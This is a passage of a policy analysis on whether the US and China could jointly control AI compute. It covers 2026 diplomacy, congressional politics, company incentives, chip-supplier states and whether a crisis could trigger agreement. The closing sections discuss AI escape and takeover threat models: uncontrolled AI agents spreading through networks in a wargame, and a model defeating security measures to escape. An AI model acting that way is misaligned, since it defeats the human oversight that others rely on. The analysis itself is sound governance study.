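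The White House version, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), is almost identical but calls the technology "super intelligence". Washington said both countries had agreed to use that term. Beijing said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The term is therefore no evidence that either government has taken up the danger of AI smarter than humans.

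Neither government's passage on the dialogue mentions chips, inspections or limits on training. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to report through the incident channel or what each side would tell the other. If a government learned that one of its companies had lost control of a model, it could apparently decide for itself whether to report it.

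In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent set out what Washington wanted from the dialogue. Besides exchanging testing methods, he hoped to compare ways of keeping human judgment in command of AI and to avoid misunderstandings between the two systems, The Straits Times reported. He had earlier suggested that the talks could cover AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to terrorists and other non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Of these topics, escaped agents are the closest to the danger that consolidation is meant to prevent. The spread of weapons to terrorists is an easier subject because both governments can oppose it without giving up anything of their own.

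In May, a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, citing Reuters, wrote that US and Chinese trade negotiators were now handling most AI issues between the two countries. The negotiators meet often, so the channel is fairly stable, and they could trade looser chip controls for other concessions. But they do not run military data centres or guard model weights, so an agreement on inspections would have to involve both countries' armed forces and intelligence agencies, which have the most secrets to protect.

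Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese account of the meeting does not describe any specific safety mechanism the leaders agreed on.

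Bessent described the most concrete result in a CNBC interview. He said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA reported that no written statement after the talks included this. Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers far more decisions, but nobody has defined a "major" action.

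A rule of this kind is much easier to accept than consolidation because it leaves every chip where it is. It regulates behaviour instead of capabilities, which is what Vaynman and Volpe recommend when a technology is too hard to inspect. It is also almost impossible to check, because inspectors could not tell whether an officer had thought about a machine's recommendation or simply approved it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces want AI so they can make decisions faster than their enemies, and that without clear limits commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

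Trump went further the next day, telling reporters that super intelligence might be "too super" and that he and Xi would therefore "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) observes that this was a change for a president who had argued that regulation would help China win. But Trump did not explain what the guardrails would contain, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. They could range from a shared checklist for testing models to a limit on training, though Bessent's speech makes something like the checklist more likely.

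The leaders' next chance to add details will be the G20 summit in Miami on 4 December. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) reported in July, citing unnamed sources, that Washington had stripped down the G20's agenda and saw the summit largely as a setting for Trump and Xi to meet. This focus might help a bilateral deal on AI, but the two leaders would also have to discuss chip controls and a trade truce that expires in January.

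### What they have refused

On the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, Trump told the APEC summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" super intelligence. VOA also quotes him as calling the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that need watching. In September he had said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

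His two positions in November are compatible if he objects to rules made by international bodies but not to rules he makes with Xi. The MIRI draft could partly meet that objection, because the United States could block its council's decisions. But the draft's ceiling on training would still be a brake of the kind he objects to, because it would almost immediately stop American companies from building larger models.

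Trump has also come close to ruling out one of the stronger forms of consolidation, which would place American chips in third countries. On 20 November he said he would not allow American companies to build data centres outside the United States and announced penalties for those that tried. Such a ban would rule out Plan A's American data centres in Mongolia and any similar scheme. Trump was thinking about investment at home and was not considering an arms-control proposal, but he is unlikely to order companies to move abroad when he wants to punish them for building there.

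Chinese officials sound friendlier to international rules. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said in October that the two countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). But he spoke of jointly developing AI as well as governing it, and neither he nor Xi proposed building less of it. A foreign ministry spokesman has said that the United Nations should have a central role, an arrangement of the sort Trump rejects. Washington and Beijing would therefore have to agree on who makes the rules before negotiating their content. But the spokesman also called the bilateral dialogue an "important pathway", so Beijing may not insist on starting at the UN.

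Wang has not said publicly whether China would admit inspectors to its data centres. The best clue is his explanation of the principles of "respect, fairness and reciprocity" that Trump and Xi adopted in September. According to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), he said that respect includes respecting each country's sovereignty and choice of political system. In his account, fairness means that neither country seeks a "unilateral absolute advantage", and reciprocity means that neither stands above the other.

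He was describing the relationship as a whole, not setting out a policy on inspections, but his words suggest which terms would be hardest for Beijing to accept. A seven-to-one ratio of compute would look like one country standing above the other. Beijing might accept inspections on equal terms in principle, and a ban on superintelligence would prevent the most absolute advantage either country could gain. But any official who disliked inspectors could still easily cite sovereignty as a reason to refuse them.

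The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects some of China's civilian nuclear sites, and inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention visit its chemical plants, so China does not reject foreign inspection on principle. However, the nuclear inspections cover only facilities that China has offered, and in both cases an international organisation sends the inspectors. Under the MIRI draft, some of the inspectors would be Americans.

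Set against the requirements of consolidation, the record of 2026 looks like this:

| What consolidation needs | What the two governments had accepted by 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A shared belief that superintelligence must not be built yet | Statements that AI should stay under human control |
| A register of chips | A channel for AI incidents, with no published duty to report any |
| Inspectors in data centres | Plans to exchange methods for testing models |
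| A ceiling on training | "Joint guardrails" that nobody has described |
| Chips moved to monitored sites or placed under foreign control | Nothing, and Trump opposes American data centres abroad |

The first row could change without negotiation if leaders changed their minds. Changing the other rows would require each government to reveal something or give something up, and so far the governments have agreed only to exchange information they choose themselves.

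### Whose consent a president would need

A US president can set up a hotline or announce guardrails without Congress, and the next president can drop them just as easily. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would "never have a problem" as long as the two of them were in charge, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Trump has about two years left in office, but consolidation might have to last for decades.

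A treaty would be harder for a later president to abandon, but it needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators voting, or 67 if all 100 vote. A president could instead ask both houses to approve the agreement by ordinary law, as Nixon did with the 1972 interim agreement to freeze Soviet and American missile launchers. That takes a majority in each house, though most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. Under either route, Congress would have to pass laws to bind companies and to pay for inspections and compensation.

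The clearest support in the Senate came from 17 Democrats, led by Chris Van Hollen, who wrote to Trump just before Xi's September visit. They asked him to seek a formal agreement on how the two countries develop, test and use advanced models, and to consider a mutual pause in development. According to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026), they regarded enforcement as central. They wanted the two governments to discuss technical ways of checking compliance, and cited the nuclear agreements with the Soviet Union as proof that rivals could do it.

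This goes well beyond anything the two governments have agreed, and a verified pause would need many of the same mechanisms as consolidation. But a treaty could require 67 Senate votes, 50 more than the 17 senators who signed the letter. Neither party holds close to 67 seats, so many Republicans would have to vote for the treaty, and no Republican signed the letter. Some of the 17 might also hesitate. A senator risks little by asking a president to consider a pause, but a vote to admit Chinese inspectors to American data centres could be used in attack advertisements at the next election.

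Democrats also disagree about what to ask of China. House Democrats sent their own letter on 18 September supporting sustained talks on AI safety. Meanwhile, Chuck Schumer, who leads the party in the Senate, was urging Trump to restrict China's access to American chips and chipmaking equipment. A senator could support both, hoping to slow China down now and bargain later, but Beijing would have reason to think that the real aim was to slow China down.

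Other members of Congress want a ban at home. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, proposed in September to outlaw superintelligence. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty similar to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026). Representative Yassamin Ansari, also a Democrat, wrote in November that Congress should pause advanced AI development and could not wait until 2027 to do so. Sanders repeated the call on the Senate floor on 2 December, describing AI as a national emergency.

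A domestic ban could help an international one. It would give the government legal power over its own companies, which it would need before it could promise Beijing anything, and it would show that Washington took the danger seriously. But an American ban would not stop a Chinese laboratory. The sponsors would soon have to explain how they would stop China too, and that would again require inspectors.

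The White House is also hostile to the ban. If Trump vetoed it, Congress could override him only with two-thirds of both houses, which is at least as hard as ratifying a treaty. The administration is divided on China. KJZZ reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured selling American chips to China, while Bessent has taken a harder line. Bessent has also done the most of any official to explain the new dialogue. Hardliners can sometimes win support for an agreement when more conciliatory officials cannot, but Bessent would first have to want an agreement.

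### Opposition to data centres

American voters seem to be turning against AI data centres faster than against AI research. In his speech, Sanders cited polling in which 70 per cent of Americans opposed AI data centres in their communities and 81 per cent thought Congress was not doing enough to regulate AI. He added that 46 of 47 communities had voted to limit or suspend data centre construction. Hindustan Times, which reported the speech, does not say who conducted the polls, when, or what they asked, so the percentages should be treated as Sanders's claims. KJZZ reported that voters in both parties showed opposition to unlimited data centre growth in the midterm elections, which supports the general direction of those figures.

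The local result of 46 out of 47 is weaker evidence of national opinion than it appears, because a question about data centres usually reaches the ballot where a company has proposed one and residents have already organised against it. Places where residents are content with their data centre, or where no company has proposed one, have no reason to hold a vote.

Even solid figures would not show support for consolidation. People who live near a proposed site often object to its noise and environmental effects, and a company can answer those complaints by choosing quieter equipment, paying the town or building in the next county. Trump advised communities to make the companies pay but not to shut them out. These remedies don't reduce the danger from superintelligence or involve foreign inspectors.

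Consolidation could make local complaints worse, because the largest campuses might receive chips from smaller sites. The neighbours of a monitored facility could then have more of what they already disliked, as well as Chinese officials living in their town. But someone who worries about superintelligence might be happy to live next to a data centre as long as inspectors could see what it was doing.

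Support is also likely to shrink as the question becomes more specific. Suppose that 81 per cent of voters want stronger regulation, six in ten of them would back a pause shared with China, and half of those would accept Chinese inspectors in return for American inspectors in China. Only about 24 per cent of voters would then support the whole package. The last two fractions are invented, and a poll that asks only about regulation cannot measure the real ones. A useful poll would ask directly about reciprocal inspections and mention their main drawback, the risk to military and commercial secrets.

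Local opposition could still affect what governments are able to do. Moratoriums slow the growth of American compute but do not affect chips already in place. In Gan's model, a pause would last longer if growth slowed on both sides, but American towns can slow growth only in the United States. If companies responded by building abroad, chips would spread to more countries, and more governments would have to sign an agreement. Trump's threat to penalise such companies would keep more chips in the United States, though his reasons are unrelated to monitoring.

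Politicians may also learn from these votes that restraining AI companies is popular, which would make them less afraid to support a pause. But they would not learn from the votes how voters would react when opponents described the pause as handing American technology to China.

### What companies would lose

The companies that warn most about AI often don't own the chips they use. Support from OpenAI and Anthropic would matter politically, but they rent most of their chips, and the owners would have to grant access to them.

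Under the MIRI draft, each kind of company would face different losses. A leading developer could keep selling its existing models, and a halt might even protect its position, because its competitors would also have to stop training larger ones. It would worry most that inspectors might leak its weights. Cloud companies would keep the income from running models but lose the growth they had built for. Nvidia would lose the most, because the draft's limits on chip research and production would restrict its main business.

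The sums involved could pay for a great deal of lobbying. At about $30,000 per H100, the 14.4 million H100-equivalents that are probably in the United States would cost some $430 billion. Newer chips provide the same capacity for less, so the real cost is lower, but neither figure includes the buildings and power plants around the chips. Chip companies have already had access to the talks. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, attended the summits in Beijing and Washington, and he favoured selling chips to China.

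Several AI executives have publicly expressed alarm. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that it was "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" over a vastly superior intelligence, and urged AI researchers to leave the "default path". Sanders quoted Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying in January that AI systems are unpredictable and hard to control. He also quoted Elon Musk, the head of xAI, who thinks humans are unlikely to be in control of AI in ten years. In July Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, called for "urgent action" on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that matches people at most mental work.

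These warnings come from people with money at stake in the technology, which makes it easier for a politician to argue that the danger is real. They are much weaker evidence that the companies would accept consolidation. An executive can believe that AI may escape human control and still think his own company should build it first. Asking for action is also a much smaller commitment than asking for limits that bind every country, and letting foreign inspectors into one's own data centre is a larger commitment still.

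Competition might push AI companies towards accepting limits. A developer that paused alone would lose customers and staff to its rivals, while a rule that applied to everyone would spare it that loss. The rule would have to cover Chinese companies to be convincing, so executives who want it would depend on the US and Chinese governments to agree on verification. Executives could help by designing data centres that inspectors could check without seeing the model weights.

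### What can be known about Beijing

Xi could commit China to accepting inspectors more easily than Trump could commit the United States. Trump would need the Senate's consent to a treaty, whereas the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which ratifies China's treaties, does not defy the party's leaders. Outsiders know far less about what would lead Xi to accept inspectors.

The public evidence of China's position consists mostly of official summaries, state media and essays by scholars at leading universities. Officials publish what suits them, and scholars at state universities have reason to stay close to official policy. If these sources don't mention an idea, it may be because Beijing opposes it, has not discussed it or does not want others to discuss it.

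Xiao recommends emergency contact points between agencies, a joint technical group that meets regularly, and shared expectations for testing models before release. Xiao also suggests that each country list the kinds of AI-enabled cyber activity it considers unacceptable. The essay does not propose inspecting data centres or limiting compute, and Xiao writes that the dialogue should have a more modest aim than ending the competition. Xiao also acknowledges that Beijing has not publicly set out a clear agenda or specific objectives for the talks, so Washington has shaped much of what is under discussion.

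A document from the same centre at Tsinghua, the Center for International Security and Strategy, argues that China has reason to talk because neither country gains if small groups acquire the ability to make biological weapons, and because, amid mistrust, a government could mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for a deliberate attack. These are reasons to share warnings, but they don't require China to stop training large models, and a government that worried mainly about terrorists might want more AI of its own for defence.

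Chinese commentators also doubt American motives. Asia Times (2026) reported that before the Washington summit, some commentators and state media claimed that Trump wanted to discuss AI because he feared China was winning. They expected Washington to tighten its controls whatever happened and thought this would only push Chinese companies to become self-sufficient. Xiao had advised both governments not to impose new technology restrictions just before a round of talks. The Commerce Department announced its rule on rented chips three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen.

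That distrust extends to equipment. A Chinese government database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model. American officials have restricted imports of some Chinese robots and power inverters because they fear the devices could be used for cyberattacks. Under consolidation, each country would have to let the other's cameras, meters and network devices into its most important data centres for monitoring, and would want to take them apart first.

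Little is known about divisions inside the Chinese government. The foreign ministry speaks warmly about cooperation, while the commerce ministry has threatened to retaliate against American chip rules, but both could be carrying out the same policy. The armed forces probably have the strongest reasons to resist inspectors, since they want AI for faster decisions and would have to open their own sites, but they do not argue about inspections in public.

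The views of Chinese companies are also hard to judge. According to Xiao, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, have begun to discuss AGI openly and stress safety testing and responsible release. Chinese companies have fewer ways to fight a decision by the party than American companies have to fight a law, so whether they agree with a decision may matter less than whether they comply.

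Local officials in China gain from investment and growth, and they sometimes protect companies from Beijing's rules. During the campaign against air pollution that began in 2013, officials in Hebei and Shandong provinces under-reported emissions and switched off monitoring equipment until the central government sent its own inspection teams. Officials might similarly protect an AI laboratory that brought their province jobs and prestige. Xi could sign a declaration of China's chips in good faith and later find that it was wrong, especially if it relied on companies admitting that they had bought smuggled chips.

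## Other states: chip suppliers, hosts and middle powers

An agreement between the United States and China would also have to restrain countries that had no part in negotiating it. Scher and colleagues think that if only those two stopped, the next closest developer would catch up, probably within a couple of years. Trump sees less competition, and said of the countries behind them, "There's nobody even close after that," as quoted in Global News' *Trump threatens U.S. firms building data centres elsewhere with major taxes*. Both could be right, because a country that is far behind today could still overtake the leaders if they stopped and it could get the chips.

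Scher and colleagues claim that a coalition led by the United States and China could attract nearly all other states and suppress dangerous AI development in the rest. The coalition would start with influence and offers of AI for permitted uses, then turn to sanctions and finally force.

### From persuasion to force

Much of the two powers' influence over other governments comes from their rivalry. In November 2026, nine countries, including Japan, South Korea, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), joined the United States in a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. They promised to work together against smuggling and the theft of sensitive technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). China's foreign ministry responded by criticising exclusive groupings. Under the MIRI draft, the same nine countries would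 have to accept a regime in which China holds a veto. They might follow Washington again, but would probably want something in return.

Access to chips is a stronger inducement. Members could buy AI chips and run them under supervision, while sales to outsiders would normally be refused. The agreement's technical body would also have to authorise and track any sale to outsiders of ordinary processors made with 28-nanometre technology or better, including those in modern phones and laptops. A country that stayed out would therefore depend on the coalition for much more than AI. It might still rent AI chips in member countries, but the coalition could end that too.

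Sanctions would require China and the United States to punish their own partners. China has kept trading with Russia despite Western sanctions over Ukraine, but an AI agreement might require it to sanction Russia.

Force is the weakest step. Russia, France and the United Kingdom have nuclear weapons, and the draft's promise not to retaliate would not bind any of them that stayed out. A threat against a state without nuclear weapons would be more believable, but the data centre under attack might belong to an American company. The coalition would need force less if it could keep chips out of a resisting country and wait for the old ones to wear out. Keeping chips out depends on the few countries that make chips and chipmaking tools.

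### The countries that make the chips

TSMC is based in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands, South Korean companies make much of the fast memory that AI chips need, and Japan supplies tools and materials. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. By comparison, each controlled good used in nuclear programmes has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

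Countries that supply chips would lose business under the MIRI draft if its council capped chip production. The council would also have to approve every transfer of AI chipmaking equipment, even between members, so China could stop a Dutch machine from going to a South Korean factory. Inspectors would monitor the factories, and the agreement's technical body would have to pass everything it learned to Washington and Beijing. China's chipmakers would benefit greatly from knowing how TSMC works. In return, the supplier countries could keep selling chips to members and would be safer from a superintelligence built elsewhere.

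Taiwan has the most to fear, since Beijing claims it as Chinese territory. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound by the agreement without signing it. It already does this with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it admits nuclear inspectors under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). But Beijing would have one of the two votes on the AI council, whereas it does not control the IAEA. Taiwan's importance to the chip industry also gives other countries a reason to defend it, which a cap on chip production would weaken.

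Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes a different arrangement called a Secure Chips Agreement. Suppliers would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that met safety rules set by a new International AI Agency. They would begin by registering chips and tracing who held them, then add security features to new ones. Countries outside the scheme could not rely on stockpiles for long, because chips soon become outdated. Suppliers would also have a reason to cut off any "compute haven" that attracted AI companies by leaving them unregulated.

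The scheme needs active support from only the United States and the four other suppliers, and it could start without China. It would cover far fewer products than the MIRI draft, since advanced AI chips make up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips. These features make it easier to start than consolidation, but it would regulate large training runs rather than halt them with a ceiling. It also couldn't constrain the United States without American consent.

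### American chips in a Gulf data centre

The Gulf states have money and energy, and they want a large AI industry. Under deals the Trump administration made in May 2025, the Saudi state-backed company Humain was to start by buying 18,000 of Nvidia's latest chips (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025, *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries*). Even if each chip were only as fast as an H100, together they could reach the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about 15 hours. Washington was also reportedly considering letting the Emirati company G42 buy the equivalent of more than a million H100s by 2027.

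The MIRI draft would let the Gulf states keep their data centres and the rent from them, but the states would give up the chance to become serious competitors in building new models. Deciding who would be in charge of the chips is harder, since the owner, the host and the user may belong to different countries.

Suppose an American company owns a data centre in the UAE and rents 1,000 H100-equivalents there to an Indian firm. The firm wants to train a model with 10^23 FLOP, which would take about 28 hours. This is below the draft's ceiling but high enough to need approval. If all the countries involved had joined, the rules would work like this:

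| Step | Who is responsible | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|
| Declare the chips | The UAE, as host | The UAE, by breaking the agreement |
| Report the training run | India, for its firm, and arguably the UAE | Either, by staying silent |
| Approve the run | American and Chinese inspectors at the site | The United States or China |
| Order a challenge inspection | The council | The United States or China |
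| Admit the inspectors within 24 hours | The UAE | The UAE, by breaking the agreement |

China could therefore stop an Indian firm from using American chips in the UAE, even if the other three governments had no objection. The Indian firm would have to submit its code and data for review, and the technical body would share information about the run with China, one of India's main rivals. If the UAE suspected the firm was cheating and asked for a challenge inspection, the United States could block it to protect the American owner's secrets.

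The UAE would have the most power in practice, since it could close the gates or seize the building. The American owner might not be able to tell inspectors what was happening inside, because cloud companies have a limited view of what their customers do. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy think Washington's best tool is the threat to refuse future export licences, because AI chips last only three to five years. That threat might deter a government planning a long-term industry, but it would do little to stop a training run that took 28 hours.

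On 20 November 2026, Trump spoke out against American data centres abroad. Keeping the chips at home would remove this problem. He argued that otherwise "China will take all of them", but also said that companies could build abroad if they paid "a tremendous tax". He hadn't yet told his officials about the plan, according to the Associated Press's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026) notes that Congress has the power to tax and that Trump did not say what authority he would use.

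If Trump went ahead, American and Chinese inspectors would have fewer countries to visit, but the countries they no longer needed to visit would have less reason to join an agreement. Projects at risk include Meta's and Anthropic's in Canada and Google's $15 billion investment in Finland, which Trump singled out, according to TechRadar's *'We're going to keep it all in this country'*. Governments that want data stored on their own soil might turn to local companies instead. In the Gulf, firms such as G42 could then have sole control of more chips, an outcome Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy consider riskier for Washington than American ownership.

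### Nuclear powers and India

Russia has few AI chips to lose, and a halt would protect its nuclear deterrent from an American or Chinese superintelligence. It might still refuse to let those two countries make the rules. KJZZ reported that Trump, Xi and Putin met together for the first time in November 2026 and agreed to continue discussing nuclear risks. Russia could ask for the same standing in AI talks.

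France and the United Kingdom have more at stake in AI itself. The French company Mistral develops large models, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Both countries could veto UN sanctions, and both are American allies, so a US president would find it hard to threaten them with force. Scher and colleagues accept that the permanent members of the Security Council will join only if the agreement serves their interests. That concession weakens their claim that the coalition could suppress any country that stayed out.

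India has large AI ambitions but comparatively few chips. A halt would stop its companies from training models as large as those American and Chinese companies already have. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an Indian opinion piece, argues that competition between the two leaders for markets gives India leverage. If so, India should bargain before the two countries reach a deal, because a joint embargo would leave it without a rival supplier. India has also refused to join the NPT, which it considers discriminatory, so it would probably object to another treaty with two classes of member.

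### Two votes for the whole world

Under the MIRI draft, the Executive Council starts with only the United States and China. It appoints the head of the technical body, sets the budget and can amend the agreement for everyone. Other members can recommend amendments, attend a review conference every three years and join the council's discussions if invited, but they have no vote.

The NPT also has two classes of member, the five recognised nuclear-weapon states and everyone else. The MIRI draft's prohibitions are fairer, because its training limits also bind the United States and China, and both must admit inspectors. But American and Chinese companies could keep running the large models they have already built, while other countries' companies could not train equivalents. The United States and China would also pay for the regime, which makes joining cheaper for other states but weakens their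 claim to a say in it.

Decision-making under the MIRI draft is less fair. Scher and colleagues say its council emulates the IAEA's board, but that board has 35 members. An amendment to the NPT binds only the states that ratify it, whereas a change to the MIRI draft would bind every member as soon as the two powers agreed. A country that disliked the change could leave only by surrendering its chips or making them unusable.

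China would have trouble defending this arrangement, because its vice-minister of science and technology said at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit that countries of every size have "equal rights to develop and use AI" (South China Morning Post, *AI deal shows China and US can work together on tech regulation*). Belfield accepts that critics could make a similar objection to his own scheme, and he expects the UAE and Saudi Arabia to resent limits on their access to chips.

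The United States and China might also agree to restrict others without restricting themselves. According to another opinion piece, the Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development*, they probably won't limit their own increasingly capable systems, but neither wants dangerous capabilities to spread to malicious actors. Such a deal would resemble the NPT far more than the MIRI draft does.

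Scher and colleagues kept the council small so that it could act quickly, and they expect it to grow. But it decides by consensus, so each new member adds a veto. If each member independently blocked one urgent proposal in ten, a council of two would pass 81 per cent of them, a council of five 59 per cent and a council of ten 35 per cent. Majority voting would avoid this, but Washington and Beijing would have to accept that other members could outvote them on decisions about their own chips.

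### What middle powers could do first

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. It asks for mandatory testing before release and shared reports of serious incidents, and raises the possibility of a UN-linked institution that could verify compliance and convene states when AI crossed certain thresholds. Twenty-two leaders initially endorsed it, including those of Germany, Canada and Australia but not those of the United States, China, Britain or France, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The list in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) includes the UAE and the Netherlands but not Japan or South Korea.

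The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that the call is not binding and does not ask for a slowdown. It therefore falls far short of consolidation, though the participating countries' interest in verification could help later. The Jakarta Post's *A Trump-Xi AI hotline is not governance. ASEAN must build its own* (2026) argues that Southeast Asian countries should create their own safeguards, but acknowledges that many lack the expertise to evaluate advanced models.

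Middle powers could bar companies from selling untested models in their markets. Companies that wanted those customers would have a reason to comply, but the rule would not stop an American company from training a more dangerous model in Texas and using it in the United States.

The chip suppliers have more leverage, at least in theory. If they stopped selling to both the United States and China, computing capacity would grow much more slowly, but the millions of chips already in the United States would keep working for years. China has its own supply chain, so a boycott would probably hurt the United States more. Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands rely on American protection, so they are unlikely to weaken the United States in a way that helps China.

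Chip suppliers would have a better chance of changing the terms of a deal that the leaders already wanted, because the coalition could not control new chips without their factories and tools. The Netherlands, for example, could refuse to put ASML under inspection until the council had more than two members.

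## Whether a crisis would change minds

The chip suppliers can improve a deal only if Washington and Beijing already want one, and in 2026 neither government proposed limiting compute. Many supporters of consolidation hope a warning shot will change that. A warning shot is an AI event that causes or nearly causes harm, that the world survives, and that could change what leaders believe about the danger.

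Early writers on AI safety often assumed that no crisis would serve as a warning, because AI would go quickly from seeming fine to being out of control. The forum post *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that this assumption looks weaker now that AI has developed more gradually and unevenly than they expected. Even if such a crisis comes, governments might not respond by giving up control of their chips.

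### From a harmful event to control of chips

For an event to lead to consolidation, four things would have to happen:

1. Leaders attribute the harm to AI.
2. Both governments see a danger that they share, and neither treats the event as an attack by its rival or a sign of its rival's weakness.
3. The event comes while governments can still control the chips that matter.
4. Control of compute looks like the remedy.

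Attribution is partly a matter of interpretation. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, quoted in a comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, argues that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". When nothing bad has happened yet, people can disagree about whether an event is a warning or a minor bug. Gwern was writing about the strange behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, and the argument is weaker for an event that does real damage. Even then, experts may disagree about the cause, and *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* claims that earlier warnings failed for this reason.

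A danger that both governments can see would also help them trust each other. In the earlier example of two alarmed governments, each saw a 42 per cent chance that the other would halt, just below the 44 per cent it needed to halt itself. If a public crisis raised each government's confidence that the other was alarmed from 60 to 90 per cent, that chance would rise to 63 per cent, and both could halt.

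Timing matters because training methods keep improving. If they become three times as efficient each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a model that takes 1,000 chips to train today would take about 37 chips in three years, over the same training time. A hidden cluster of that size would be much harder to find.

Leaders who blame AI could also choose a different remedy, such as stronger cyber defences or a ban on a single product. If an event had a 60 per cent chance of clearing each of the four hurdles in turn, it would have a 13 per cent chance of clearing them all. With ten such events, there would be a 75 per cent chance that at least one cleared all four, but only if the outcomes were independent. They probably wouldn't be, since two governments that blame each other for one crisis are likely to blame each other for the next.

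### Three imagined crises

A large cyber failure would be hard to attribute. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a massive cyberattack that the government was struggling to trace. They wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI agent. About a week later in game time, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading through the world's networks. A real government might not get such a clear answer, and if it retaliated against China before it knew the cause, a joint halt would become much harder to negotiate.

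Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by then. They wanted faster analysis of AI systems, more resilient infrastructure, and a plan for finding and shutting down compromised machines. A government could pursue all of these without an agreement with China. But a register of AI chips might help investigators find the machines running the agents, so leaders could come to see control of compute as part of the answer.

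An AI-assisted pathogen would threaten every country, so governments might more easily see it as a common danger. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, using ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, an accidental release of an AI-generated virus caused a pandemic while states and other groups raced to acquire similar weapons. Participants' recommendations depended partly on whether they thought it more useful to restrict AI models or to focus on the people who might misuse them. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning.

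It could also take years to establish whether AI had helped design a virus. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether the virus behind COVID-19 came from a laboratory. To show that AI was involved, investigators would need records from the designers or from the company whose model they used. Limits on chips would also seem an indirect remedy. If the designers had used a model that anyone could download, a cap on new training would not stop people from using it. Governments could act more directly by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

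An AI system caught trying to escape would give states the clearest reason to control compute, because a larger training run might produce a system that succeeds. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* argues that some behaviour would be unmistakable, such as a model defeating security measures in a way that only an escape attempt could explain. The post accepts that milder versions would look more harmless, and warns that a model capable of an unmistakable attempt might already have caused a catastrophe in some other way.

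Even a clear attempt by an AI to escape might not persuade a foreign government. The evidence would be in one company's records, which the company might keep private to protect its secrets. Beijing could conclude that American developers were careless, or that their models were more advanced than it had thought. The company could also reassure people that its safeguards had worked. A pandemic would frighten far more people than a failed escape in a laboratory, but the failed escape would have much clearer implications for how compute should be controlled.

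### Why a crisis might be enough

Political scientists have found that sudden events can break a long deadlock. John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that problems, worked-out proposals and favourable politics usually develop separately, and that governments make large changes in the short periods, or "policy windows", when advocates bring the three together. Thomas Birkland studied disasters as "focusing events" in *After Disaster* (1997), including the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989. Congress had argued for more than a decade about who should pay for oil spills, and it passed a law the year after the accident.

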